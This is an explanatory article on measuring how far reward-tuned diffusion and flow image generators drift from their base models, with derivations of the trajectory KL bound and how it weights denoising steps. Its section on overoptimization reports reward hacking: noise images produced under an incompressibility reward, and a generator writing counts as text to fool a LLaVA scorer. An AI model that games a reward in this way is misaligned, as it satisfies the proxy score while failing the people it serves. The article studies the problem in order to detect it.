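# Distance from the base model as a sign of overoptimization in image generators

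## Reward-tuned image generators and the reason for measuring distance from the base model

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which produces a base model whose pictures resemble that collection. Users usually want something more specific than resemblance, so developers often train the model further by scoring its images automatically and adjusting its weights to raise the scores. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want from the images. The generator produced by this extra training is the tuned model.

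Proxy rewards have flaws, and training can raise a score by exploiting them as well as by improving the pictures. To catch this, researchers keep a frozen copy of the base model and measure how far the tuned model has moved from it. They often treat a large move as a warning. Whether that is justified depends on what the number measures and how much the tuning was meant to change.

### From noise to an image

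Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive the diffusion version from scratch. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step number $t$ grows, so the last $x_t$ is almost pure noise. The network takes $x_t$, the step number and the prompt as inputs and learns to predict the noise. Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise $x_T$ and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step until it reaches $x_0$. In the standard version, each step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution, with the mean given by the network and the variance by a preset schedule. The whole sequence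 from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is called the denoising path, or trajectory.

Flow matching replaces diffusion's curved mixing rule with a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ along it. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) used this form for Stable Diffusion 3, and the FLUX models use it too. Diffusion and flow-matching models usually work on a latent, a smaller array of numbers that an autoencoder compresses the image into, rather than on pixels. The model denoises the latent, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

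The sampler sets how many steps are taken and how much fresh noise is added at each. A deterministic sampler adds none, so for a given prompt the starting noise alone determines the image, while a random sampler adds some at every step. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) convert a flow model's deterministic sampler into a random one that keeps the same distribution of $x_t$ at every $t$, and at 40 steps the two produce images that look alike. The seed is the number that initialises the random number generator, so the same model, prompt, sampler and seed reproduce the same image. Running the base and tuned models with the same prompt, sampler and seed gives a matched pair of images.

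Guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt. The sampler runs the network once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, then extrapolates:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

At $w=1$ the guided prediction is the plain prediction for the prompt, and larger values push it further from the prediction made without the prompt. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, use $w=5$ with 50 sampling steps. In one of their experiments, results deteriorated quickly after the first round when they trained only the prediction with the prompt. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated, and training on the guided prediction fixed the problem. A model's distribution of images therefore always depends on the sampler settings and on guidance, which is easy to overlook when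 comparing two models.

### Three ways of tuning towards a reward

Policy-gradient methods treat each denoising step as an action and give the reward after the last one. The probability of a finished image is intractable, but each step is a Gaussian with known mean and variance, so its probability can be computed exactly. Training generates a batch of images, scores them, and raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores. The reward can be a black box. Black and colleagues introduced one such method, DDPO, and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) developed a similar one at the same time. Flow-GRPO applies the approach to flow models and scores each image relative to others made for the same prompt.

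When the reward is a differentiable network, training can instead compute how the score changes with each pixel and backpropagate that gradient through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ReFL and DRaFT are the usual examples. Fan and colleagues decided against this method because backpropagating through many steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. The method also cannot directly use a reward that counts objects or misspelled letters. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) relay a suspicion from earlier work that direct access to the reward's gradient makes the reward's flaws easier to exploit.

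Reward-weighted regression trains the generator on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to those that scored well. Black and colleagues found it clearly weaker than policy gradients, and attributed the gap to the denoising loss only bounding the likelihood of an image. But *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods in this family, which keep drawing fresh images from the current model. The methods' developers report training up to about 50 times faster than policy gradients over denoising steps, at comparable reward.

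### The rewards

Six proxy rewards recur in this work. Four of them rest on networks that relate images to text, CLIP or BLIP.

| Reward | What it computes |
|---|---|
| PickScore | A preference score from a CLIP network fine-tuned on people's choices between images for the same prompt |
| HPSv2 | A preference score from another CLIP network, fine-tuned on a different set of human preferences |
| ImageReward | A preference score from a BLIP network that combines image and prompt |
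| Aesthetic score | A linear function of CLIP image features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings; it ignores the prompt |
| GenEval | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects, counts, colours and positions |
| Text rendering (OCR) | How closely the lettering in the image matches the requested text |

The last two follow explicit rules. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues set the GenEval reward to $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so three giraffes where the prompt asks for four earn 0.75. For text, they divide the number of character edits needed to correct the lettering by the length of the requested text, then subtract the result from one, with a floor at zero. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" also earns 0.75. Neither reward depends on whether the picture is pleasant to look at.

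The learned scores are broader, but they have gaps too. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible structural defects and the other did not. HPSv2 scored the image without defects higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance, while the aesthetic score did so in 84 and ImageReward in 133. The set is small and hand-picked, but a reward that so often fails to penalize broken limbs and warped objects does little to train a generator to avoid them.

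### KL divergence and the reweighted base model

The standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that for some prompt the base model is equally likely to produce a photograph or a drawing, while the tuned model produces a drawing 90% of the time and a photograph otherwise. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters.

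Reward tuning normally uses the KL divergence with the tuned model first. This divergence rises little when the tuned model stops making some kinds of images the base model made, but rises a lot when it often makes images the base model hardly ever made. If half of the base model's images were drawings, a tuned model that makes only drawings has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. One that always makes something the base model produced once in a million images has a divergence of about 13.8 nats.

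Many tuning methods build this quantity into their goal. In the form that Passaro and colleagues give, training looks for the distribution of images $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The divergence here is the output KL, since it concerns finished images only. The best possible $p$ has a simple form:

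$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $p^*$ back in. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which is largest when $p$ equals $p^*$. (In the reward-weighted regression of Black and colleagues, $\beta$ multiplies the reward instead of dividing it.)

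If drawings earn a reward of 1 and photographs 0 in the example above, the optimal model at $\beta=1$ makes drawings 73% of the time, and its divergence from the base model is 0.11 nats. At $\beta=0.5$, it makes drawings 88% of the time, and the divergence is 0.33 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, almost every image is a drawing, and the divergence is close to its maximum of 0.69 nats.

The formula raises an image's relative probability by the same factor whether the added reward comes from a real improvement or a flaw in the scoring. At $\beta=1$, three extra points multiply that probability by $e^3$, about 20, in either case. The reward and $\beta$ determine how far the ideal tuned model moves from the base model, but not whether its images are better.

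Real training only approximates this optimum. The output KL is also intractable to compute, because the probability of a finished image is a sum over every denoising path that could produce it. Fan and colleagues therefore penalise an upper bound, the KL divergence summed over the denoising steps.

### Overoptimization and reward hacking

Overoptimization means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop improving the images. The worst cases come from reward hacking, in which training raises the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws while true quality falls. Black and colleagues report an example of such a flaw in a crude reward and another in a sophisticated one.

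The crude reward was incompressibility. The researchers fixed the image size at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded larger files after JPEG compression, using prompts that named animals. Fine detail and sharp edges compress badly, so at first the pictures gained both. With more training, the animals disappeared and the tuned model produced high-frequency noise. The reward measured file size accurately but had no term for whether the picture showed the animal.

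The other reward came from LLaVA, a vision-language model that describes images in words. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and an image scored well when LLaVA's description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number in the image, which was easier than drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA's description used the written number as the count. Misleading a model with text in an image is known as a typographic attack.

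Black and colleagues describe overoptimization as a state in which the model "diverges too far from the original distribution to be useful", which makes distance part of the definition. Their noise images fit this definition well, and their turtle images fit it less well. The paper gives no distances for either, but a picture of turtles with a garbled caption looks much closer to something the base model would make than static does.

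A large move away from the base model can also be the intended result of tuning. One reward in the same paper was for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", on which the base model had never succeeded, and tuning made the images much more faithful to such prompts. Succeeding on such a prompt requires moving away from the base model. Raising the success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten requires an output KL of at least 5.9 nats, over eight times the KL from turning every photograph in the earlier example into a drawing.

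Telling real improvement from overoptimization requires a held-out measure, meaning a score or human judgement that training did not optimise. Black and colleagues trained one model on ImageReward and tracked the aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", that score began to drop within 25,000 reward evaluations.

Overoptimization also affects stronger generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tuned the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone. PickScore kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then declined. Even the best checkpoint won only 46% of comparisons with the base model according to one AI judge, and 52% according to another. After they added rewards for following the prompt and checks for known exploits, the tuned model gained 69 points over the base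 model in blind user votes, so the problem was the reward rather than tuning itself. The symptoms vary with the reward. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting for PickScore and HPS. Ban and colleagues found unrequested garbled text, and photorealism where the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. They judged the photorealism against the base model's image for the same prompt, since excess photorealism may not be apparent from a single picture.

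### Penalty and indicator

Researchers use distance from the base model in two ways. One is as a penalty in the training objective, which limits how far the tuned model moves from the base model. Fan and colleagues add it because a model trained on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose the base model's skill. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the tuned model reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with or without the penalty, up from 0.63, but image quality fell much more without it. On DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, the base model scored 4.07, the penalised model 4.01 and the unpenalised model 2.77.

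Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. They picked by hand the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated, and cited language-model results suggesting that a penalty might work no better than stopping early. The training curves of Liu and colleagues suggest otherwise for images, because the penalised run took longer but reached the same reward without losing image quality.

Researchers can also use distance as an indicator, computing it at a checkpoint to try to infer what training has done, without including it in the training objective. Passaro and colleagues use distance both as a penalty and as an indicator. During training, they penalise the squared difference between the base and tuned models' velocity predictions. Afterwards, they report "drift", a distance between 64 base images and 64 tuned images for each prompt, and compare methods at equal reward.

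A penalty on distance from the base model can be useful even if it penalizes good and bad changes alike, because training can still make a change when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. When distance is used as an indicator, no reward offsets it, so the distance alone has to help tell good changes from bad ones. Penalizing a distance also makes it less useful as an indicator. A heavy penalty keeps the distance small whether or not the gain in reward is real, so a small distance after such a run is weak evidence that the reward was not exploited.

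## KL divergence summed over the denoising steps

The output KL compares finished images and ignores how each model made them, which is what a measure of change in the images should do. But it is intractable, because the probability of an image $x_0$ for a prompt $c$ is an integral over every path that ends in it:

$$p(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T .$$

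For a 50-step sampler and a latent of 16,384 numbers, this integral runs over more than 800,000 variables. Drawing paths at random and counting those that reach the image is not a useful way to estimate it, because practically none do.

Fan and colleagues compare the denoising paths of the fine-tuned and base models instead. They note that every token a language model samples is part of its answer, so a KL divergence over the whole sequence is the right quantity. An image generator's user sees only the end of the path, so they would have preferred to penalise only the KL divergence between the two models' final image distributions. They prove in DPOK that the sum of the KL divergences over the denoising steps, which is easy to compute, is never smaller than this output KL.

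### The bound and its proof

The proof relies on both models starting from the same standard Gaussian noise and drawing each step from a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_t^2$. The variances match because DPOK trains only the mean. The tuned and base models' means at a noisy state $x_t$ are $\mu_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t)$, with the prompt omitted from the notation.

Consider a single step. If the next state is $y$, the log of the ratio between the tuned model's density and the base model's density is

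$$\frac{\|y-\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t)\|^2-\|y-\mu_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The KL divergence of the step is the average of this expression when the tuned model draws $y$. The squared distance from $y$ to the tuned mean then averages $d\sigma_t^2$, where $d$ is the number of values in the latent. The squared distance to the base mean averages the same amount plus the squared distance between the means. The noise cancels, which leaves

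$$D_t(x_t)=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)-\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) writes the same expression as half the squared distance between the means, with distance measured in units of the step's standard deviation. Moving the mean by one standard deviation therefore gives a KL divergence of half a nat, and moving it by two gives two nats.

The probability of a whole path is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of its steps. In the ratio between the models the starting noise cancels, and the logarithm turns the product of steps into a sum. Averaging over paths that the tuned model draws gives the trajectory KL:

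$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{paths})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned paths}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)-\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

The KL divergence summed over the denoising steps exactly equals the trajectory KL. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) also derives this equality. Its training objective allows a different weight for each step's KL, and the total penalty is a multiple of the trajectory KL only when all the weights are equal.

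The inequality enters when the comparison moves from paths to images. The KL divergence between two sets of paths splits into the divergence between their endpoints and an average divergence between the routes that lead to the same endpoint:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{paths})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{images})+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim\text{tuned}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{routes to }x_0)\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the trajectory KL is at least the output KL. Fan and colleagues cite the general form of this fact, the data processing inequality, under which discarding information (here, the intermediate states) cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The bound is loose whenever the two models reach similar images through different intermediate states.

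DPOK uses the sum as a penalty but simplifies its gradient. Changing the network's weights alters both the difference at each state and which states the path visits. Fan and colleagues left the second effect out of the gradient because it took a lot of computation and training worked well without it. The omission affects only the penalty, because measuring the sum at a checkpoint doesn't require a gradient.

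### The same sum in terms of network outputs

Networks usually predict noise or velocity, not the mean of the next state. In the standard diffusion sampler the mean is

$$\mu(x_t)=\frac{x_t-k_t\,\epsilon(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad k_t=\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Here $\epsilon(x_t,t)$ is the predicted noise, $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that the training process adds at step $t$, $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$. Both models see the same $x_t$, so that term drops out of the difference:

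$$D_t(x_t)=\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\|\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\|^2 .$$

Developers usually set $\sigma_t^2$ to $\beta_t$ or to the smaller value $\beta_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. The smaller value is zero at the last step, because $\bar\alpha_0=1$, so the formula divides by zero there. Developers can set a minimum variance, but the total then depends on the minimum they choose. They can also leave out the last step, in which case the sum bounds the divergence between the latents one step before the end.

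For flow models, Liu and colleagues give the corresponding formula in Flow-GRPO. Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the image), $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $v$ is the predicted velocity. Their random sampler adds noise with variance $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$ at each step. The velocity enters the mean of the step through its usual contribution, $v\,\Delta t$, and again through a correction that keeps the distribution of $x_t$ unchanged despite the added noise. Together they make the difference in means

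$$\Delta t\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)\big(v_{\text{tuned}}-v_{\text{base}}\big),$$

up to sign. Squaring this and dividing by twice the variance gives

$$D_t(x_t)=\frac{\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\|v_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t)-v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\|^2 .$$

Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where the constant $a$ controls how random the sampler is.

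### Estimating it

To estimate the trajectory KL of a checkpoint, choose a set of prompts and fix the sampler's number of steps, noise level and guidance weight. For each prompt, draw several paths from the tuned model and store every intermediate state. Then run the base network on the stored states, with the same prompt and $t$, and subtract its prediction from the tuned network's. At each step, square each value of the difference, add up the squares over the latent, and multiply by the weight for that step. Add up the steps to get the estimate for one path. Average the paths for each prompt, then average the prompts.

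The main extra computation is one pass of the base network for each denoising step. The calculation uses neither decoded images nor the reward.

The states have to come from the tuned model. With states from the base model, the same calculation estimates the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(base ‖ tuned). It then bounds the output KL in that direction, which was 0.51 nats instead of 0.37 in the earlier example of photographs and drawings.

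If the sampler uses guided predictions, the difference has to use them too, with the same guidance weight $w$ in both models. If tuning changed only the prediction made with the prompt, guidance multiplies that change by $w$ and the KL of each step by $w^2$. At $w=5$, the KL computed from guided predictions is 25 times as large as the KL computed from unguided ones at the same states.

Paths for the same prompt resemble each other, so the error bar should be calculated from the spread between prompts. If the KL estimates for 100 prompts average 40 nats with a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is $15/\sqrt{100}=1.5$ nats, and a 95% interval runs from about 37 to 43. This interval accounts for the choice of prompts and the randomness of sampling, but not for the gap between the trajectory KL and the output KL.

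The log of the probability ratio along each sampled path also estimates the same quantity, without the closed form. This estimate is correct on average but noisier. For a path whose closed-form total is 50 nats, the noise in the steps adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 nats. When the true divergence is small, a single path can give a negative value.

The KL divergence is a sum over the latent's values, but it is often confused with an average. For a latent with 65,536 values, a reported average of 0.001 corresponds to a divergence of about 66 nats. Doubling an image's side length quadruples the number of latent values, so the same average difference per value gives four times the divergence. Comparing trajectory KLs in nats across generators of different resolution is therefore risky, even when all of them were computed with the correct formula.

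### How much each step counts

With the noise level that Liu and colleagues chose, the Flow-GRPO weight simplifies to

$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{a}{2}\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

They trained with $a=0.7$ and ten steps, so on an even grid $\Delta t=0.1$ and the weight is $0.158\,(1-t)/t$. The table gives this weight at three values of $t$. Its last two columns give the equivalent weights for the model's estimates of the noise and the clean image. A velocity $v$ at state $x_t$ implies an estimate of $x_t+(1-t)v$ for the noise and $x_t-tv$ for the clean image.

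| $t$ | Noise level $\sigma_t$ | Weight on squared velocity difference | Weight on squared difference in implied noise | Weight on squared difference in implied clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, near noise | 2.10 | 0.018 | 1.76 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.158 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1, near the image | 0.23 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 142 |

The same velocity difference counts 81 times as much at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. This ratio does not depend on $a$ or on the step length. If the squared velocity difference were constant along the path, the last step would contribute 47% of the total and the last two 67%, while the four steps from $t=0.9$ to $t=0.6$ would contribute less than 8%. (The step out of pure noise, at $t=1$, needs separate treatment because the formula for $\sigma_t$ divides by zero there.)

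The ratio of 81 applies only to velocities. For differences in the implied noise, the two ends count equally and the middle counts least. For differences in the implied clean image, the ratio is 6,561, so a difference near the end of the path adds as much to the KL divergence as one 81 times as large near the beginning. The number of nats is the same in all three columns, since each is a different way of writing the same quantity. But a plot of raw velocity differences against time will give a different impression of where the model changed than a plot of noise differences.

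These weights matter because the steps affect the image differently. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) argues that early steps determine the broad kind of image and late steps fill in detail. Adding noise multiplies the distance between any two clean images by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which shrinks as the noise grows. Early in denoising, a noisy state could therefore have come from either image and can still lead to either, but by the late steps the outcome is settled.

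They show this in one dimension with data clustered around −1 and 1. Starting from a single noisy state, they draw many denoised samples using the exact score, the gradient of the log density that a diffusion network learns to approximate. From a very noisy state, the samples land in both clusters, while from a lightly noised state, denoising only adjusts their position within one cluster.

The paper's sampling experiments support the same conclusion as the toy, although a toy with two clusters and an exact score is much simpler than an image generator. Jena and colleagues let the base model dominate the early steps and the tuned model the late ones. The images kept much of the base model's variety in pose and background and had the tuned model's polish, and 36 participants casting over 1,500 votes preferred them to the plain tuned model's images for both diversity and quality. The method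 did little to improve how well images matched their prompts. Jena and colleagues had assumed that every kind of image the base model makes has a high-reward version nearby, and they concede that this may fail for object counts and spatial relations. One would expect it to fail there if early steps fix the layout.

Further evidence comes from video. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tuned a 27-billion-parameter model that uses separate networks for high and low noise. They trained only the low-noise network, which handles the late steps, and still raised the similarity between the generated faces and the input face by 20.1%. Identity in small faces depends largely on fine detail.

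The weights and the division of labour between steps suggest that the trajectory KL is much more sensitive to detail than to composition. Suppose tuning teaches a model to draw four wolves where the base model drew three. The two networks differ while the layout is forming, at steps with a low weight. Once a fourth wolf is recognisable in the noisy latent, the base network, given the same latent, will mostly denoise it as a wolf too, so the difference should shrink. If tuning instead teaches the model to draw sharper fur, the networks differ during the late steps, where even a small difference adds a lot to the KL. A change in count that every viewer would notice may therefore add fewer nats than a change in texture that few would. This is an inference from the formula, since no experiment in these papers breaks the trajectory KL down by step for the two kinds of change.

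Jena and colleagues object that the usual KL penalty restrains the whole path indiscriminately. They argue that regularisation should be strong in the early steps, to protect variety, and weak in the late ones, to let the style change. When the exact trajectory KL is written in terms of velocities, its weights follow nearly the opposite pattern. A penalty weighted towards early steps may well be better for training, but its value would no longer be the trajectory KL.

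### The sampler's noise and the deterministic case

Because $\sigma_t$ appears in the formula, the trajectory KL depends on the sampler as well as on the two networks. If the velocity differences stay fixed, lowering $a$ from 0.7 to 0.1 makes the weight at every step 32 times as large. The weight is smallest at $a=\sqrt2$ and rises above that value. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), which applies the same bound to flow models used as policies, uses a sampler with exactly the noise level given by $a=\sqrt2$. Under that sampler, the two networks' step means differ by twice the step length times the velocity difference, as the Flow-GRPO expression gives when $a^2=2$.

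The sum also depends on the number of steps. With $a=0.7$ and a constant squared velocity difference of 1, it is 3.1 nats on an even grid of ten steps and 5.2 on a grid of forty, because the finer grid has states closer to the image, where the weight is highest. Liu and colleagues train with ten steps and evaluate with forty. At ten steps their random sampler produces visible colour drift and blurred detail. This doesn't harm training, because the reward only has to rank images against each other, but the KL values from training are for a rougher sampler than the one that makes the final images.

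The trajectory KL is not useful for a deterministic sampler, which is the limit in which the noise disappears. Each network then maps $x_t$ to a single next state. Unless the two networks agree at every step, in which case the divergence is zero, the tuned model reaches a state that has zero probability under the base model. The divergence is then infinite, whether tuning has barely altered the model or ruined it.

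The continuous-time theory has the same restriction. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) gives the trajectory KL as

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}\int_0^T\frac{\|u_s\|^2}{\gamma_s^2}\,ds ,$$

where $u_s$ is the change that tuning makes to the drift, the non-random part of the motion, and $\gamma_s$ is the noise level. The formula assumes that both processes have the same starting distribution and the same noise. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) states the further condition that the noise must not vanish. Otherwise the base model's paths do not cover the tuned model's, and there is no finite density ratio to average.

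The KL between the output distributions can still be finite with a deterministic sampler, because the sampler turns random starting noise into a spread of images, and the spreads from the two models can overlap almost completely. In principle, one can compute this KL by tracking how the network stretches and compresses probability along the sampling path, but Liu and colleagues rejected such calculations during training as too computationally demanding.

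The usual solution is to measure the KL with the random version of the sampler. This is reasonable for the base model, since the random and deterministic versions are built to give the same distribution at every $t$. But the conversion between them assumes that the velocity has a particular relation to the density of the noisy states. Reward tuning does nothing to preserve that relation, so the tuned model's two samplers may give different distributions. A trajectory KL from the random sampler bounds the change in that sampler's images, but users who generate images deterministically may see a somewhat different change.

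### Three quantities called KL

Papers on reward tuning use "KL" for at least three different calculations. These are easy to confuse because they all square the difference between two networks' predictions.

| Quantity | Where the two networks are compared | Weight on each step | Relation to the output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory KL | States on the tuned model's own random paths | Fixed by the sampler's noise | Upper bound |
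| Unweighted prediction difference | States on sampling paths | The same for every step | No general bound |
| Re-noised difference | Finished images with fresh noise added | Chosen by the training method | Bound only under further conditions |

Jena and colleagues start with Fan and colleagues' bound but replace it with the unweighted sum $\sum_t\|\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}-\epsilon_{\text{base}}\|^2$, multiplied by a single coefficient $\lambda$. Without the weights, the sum can fall below the output KL when a missing weight is greater than one, as it is for velocities at $t=0.1$ in the table above. Multiplying the sum by the largest missing weight would restore a bound, though a looser one. For one of their two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4, they also sample with DDIM, which people normally run without noise. Without noise, there are no finite weights to restore.

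An unweighted difference can still work as a penalty, because a larger difference still counts against the model during training. But its scale is hard to interpret. In the same experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave its best images at $\lambda=0.1$ and broke down at $\lambda=10$, while the larger SDXL produced good images at $\lambda=10$. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each model solves this problem during training, but a reader who sees only the value of the difference in a results table can't correct for its scale.

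Shen and colleagues keep the weights but sum over only the last four steps of an eight-step sampler. Their formula sets this sum equal to the KL divergence between whole paths, which would be true only if the first four steps were the same in both models. That may be nearly true for the 27-billion-parameter model, whose high-noise network stayed frozen, but there is no such reason to expect it for their other models, which use one network for every step. They report that the sum stays low and steady with the penalty and climbs quickly and erratically without it. These curves confirm that the penalty limits the late-step difference it penalises, but they don't cover the early steps.

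The re-noised difference adds fresh noise to a finished image to get a state $x_t$ and compares the two networks there, without following the sampling path. This is fast and convenient for methods that train on finished images. Fan and colleagues use one form of it in their supervised baseline, with images from the base model. Using those images reverses the direction of the divergence and limits the comparison to images the base model already makes, so the penalty doesn't cover anything new the tuned model has learned to produce. In tests on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the re-noised penalty reduced over-saturated colours but generally lowered ImageReward as well, while the penalty on the tuned model's own paths kept both ImageReward and the aesthetic score high. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed images, although the two runs also used different training algorithms.

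Passaro and colleagues re-noise images from a recent copy of the model in training, which removes most of that problem. They point out that a correctly weighted squared velocity difference equals the trajectory KL, and that the plain version used in practice only approximates it. At the ideal optimum of the KL-regularised objective, adding noise to a tuned image produces the same kind of intermediate states as the optimal sampling process. Partway through training, however, re-noised versions of the network's final images can differ from the states it visits while sampling. The bound applies to the states visited while sampling.

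These methods also weight the denoising steps differently from the trajectory KL. RAM, the training method that Passaro and colleagues build on, weights the squared difference by $2t$, which is nine times as large at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$. AdvantageFlow, a related method, uses $t^2$, for a ratio of 81. The Flow-GRPO formula has the same ratio in the opposite direction, with more weight at the less noisy end. The choice of "KL" could therefore change which of two models looks farther from the base model. A model that had changed mostly in fine texture would look far from the base by the trajectory KL and close to it by AdvantageFlow's weighting, while the reverse could hold for a model that had changed mostly in layout.

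## The gap between trajectory KL and the change in the images

Even a correctly computed trajectory KL can be much larger than the output KL. The excess, or gap, is the average divergence between the two models' routes to the same image, and it follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a path equals the probability of its finished image $x_0$ times the probability of the earlier states given that image:

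$$p(x_0,\dots,x_T)=p(x_0)\;p(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid x_0).$$

The trajectory KL is the log ratio of the tuned model's path probability to the base model's, averaged over the tuned model's paths. If each path probability is written as the probability of the final image times the probability of the path given that image, the first factor gives the output KL and the second gives the gap. Han and colleagues apply the same chain rule from noise to image, which gives a sum over denoising steps. Both factorizations give the same total, but only the one that starts from the image separates the change in the images from the change in how the models reach them.

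A one-step generator whose "images" are single numbers shows how large the gap can be. The starting noise $x$ is standard normal. The base model outputs $x$ plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tuned model outputs $-x$ plus the same kind of noise. Both sets of outputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1.25, so the output KL is 0. But for a given $x$, the two models' mean outputs differ by $2x$, so the KL of the step is $(2x)^2/(2\times 0.25)=8x^2$. Since $x^2$ averages 1, the trajectory KL is 8 nats.

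Working backwards from the output gives the same trajectory KL. Given an output $y$, the starting noise is normal with mean $0.8y$ under the base model and $-0.8y$ under the tuned model, with variance 0.2 in both cases. The KL between these distributions is $(1.6y)^2/0.4=6.4y^2$, and $y^2$ averages 1.25, so the average KL is 8 nats. If the fresh noise had standard deviation 0.1 instead, the trajectory KL would be 200 nats, but the two models' outputs would still have the same distribution.

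Although nothing in reward tuning favors mirroring the noise, tuning can change which starting noises lead to which images. That change adds to the trajectory KL even if someone drawing random seeds would see no difference.

### Memoryless noise schedules

The gap in the mirrored example arises because the starting noise largely determines the output. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, call a sampler memoryless if the base model's starting noise and finished image are statistically independent. For a flow model with straight-line mixing, their memoryless schedule is $\sigma_t=\sqrt{2t/(1-t)}$, which is the Flow-GRPO schedule with $a=\sqrt2$. The noise is infinite at the start, which removes the influence of $x_T$, and falls to zero as the image forms. DDPM, the original random sampler for diffusion models, corresponds to the memoryless schedule in the limit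 of many steps. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) treats the deterministic and memoryless samplers as two settings of one noise schedule.

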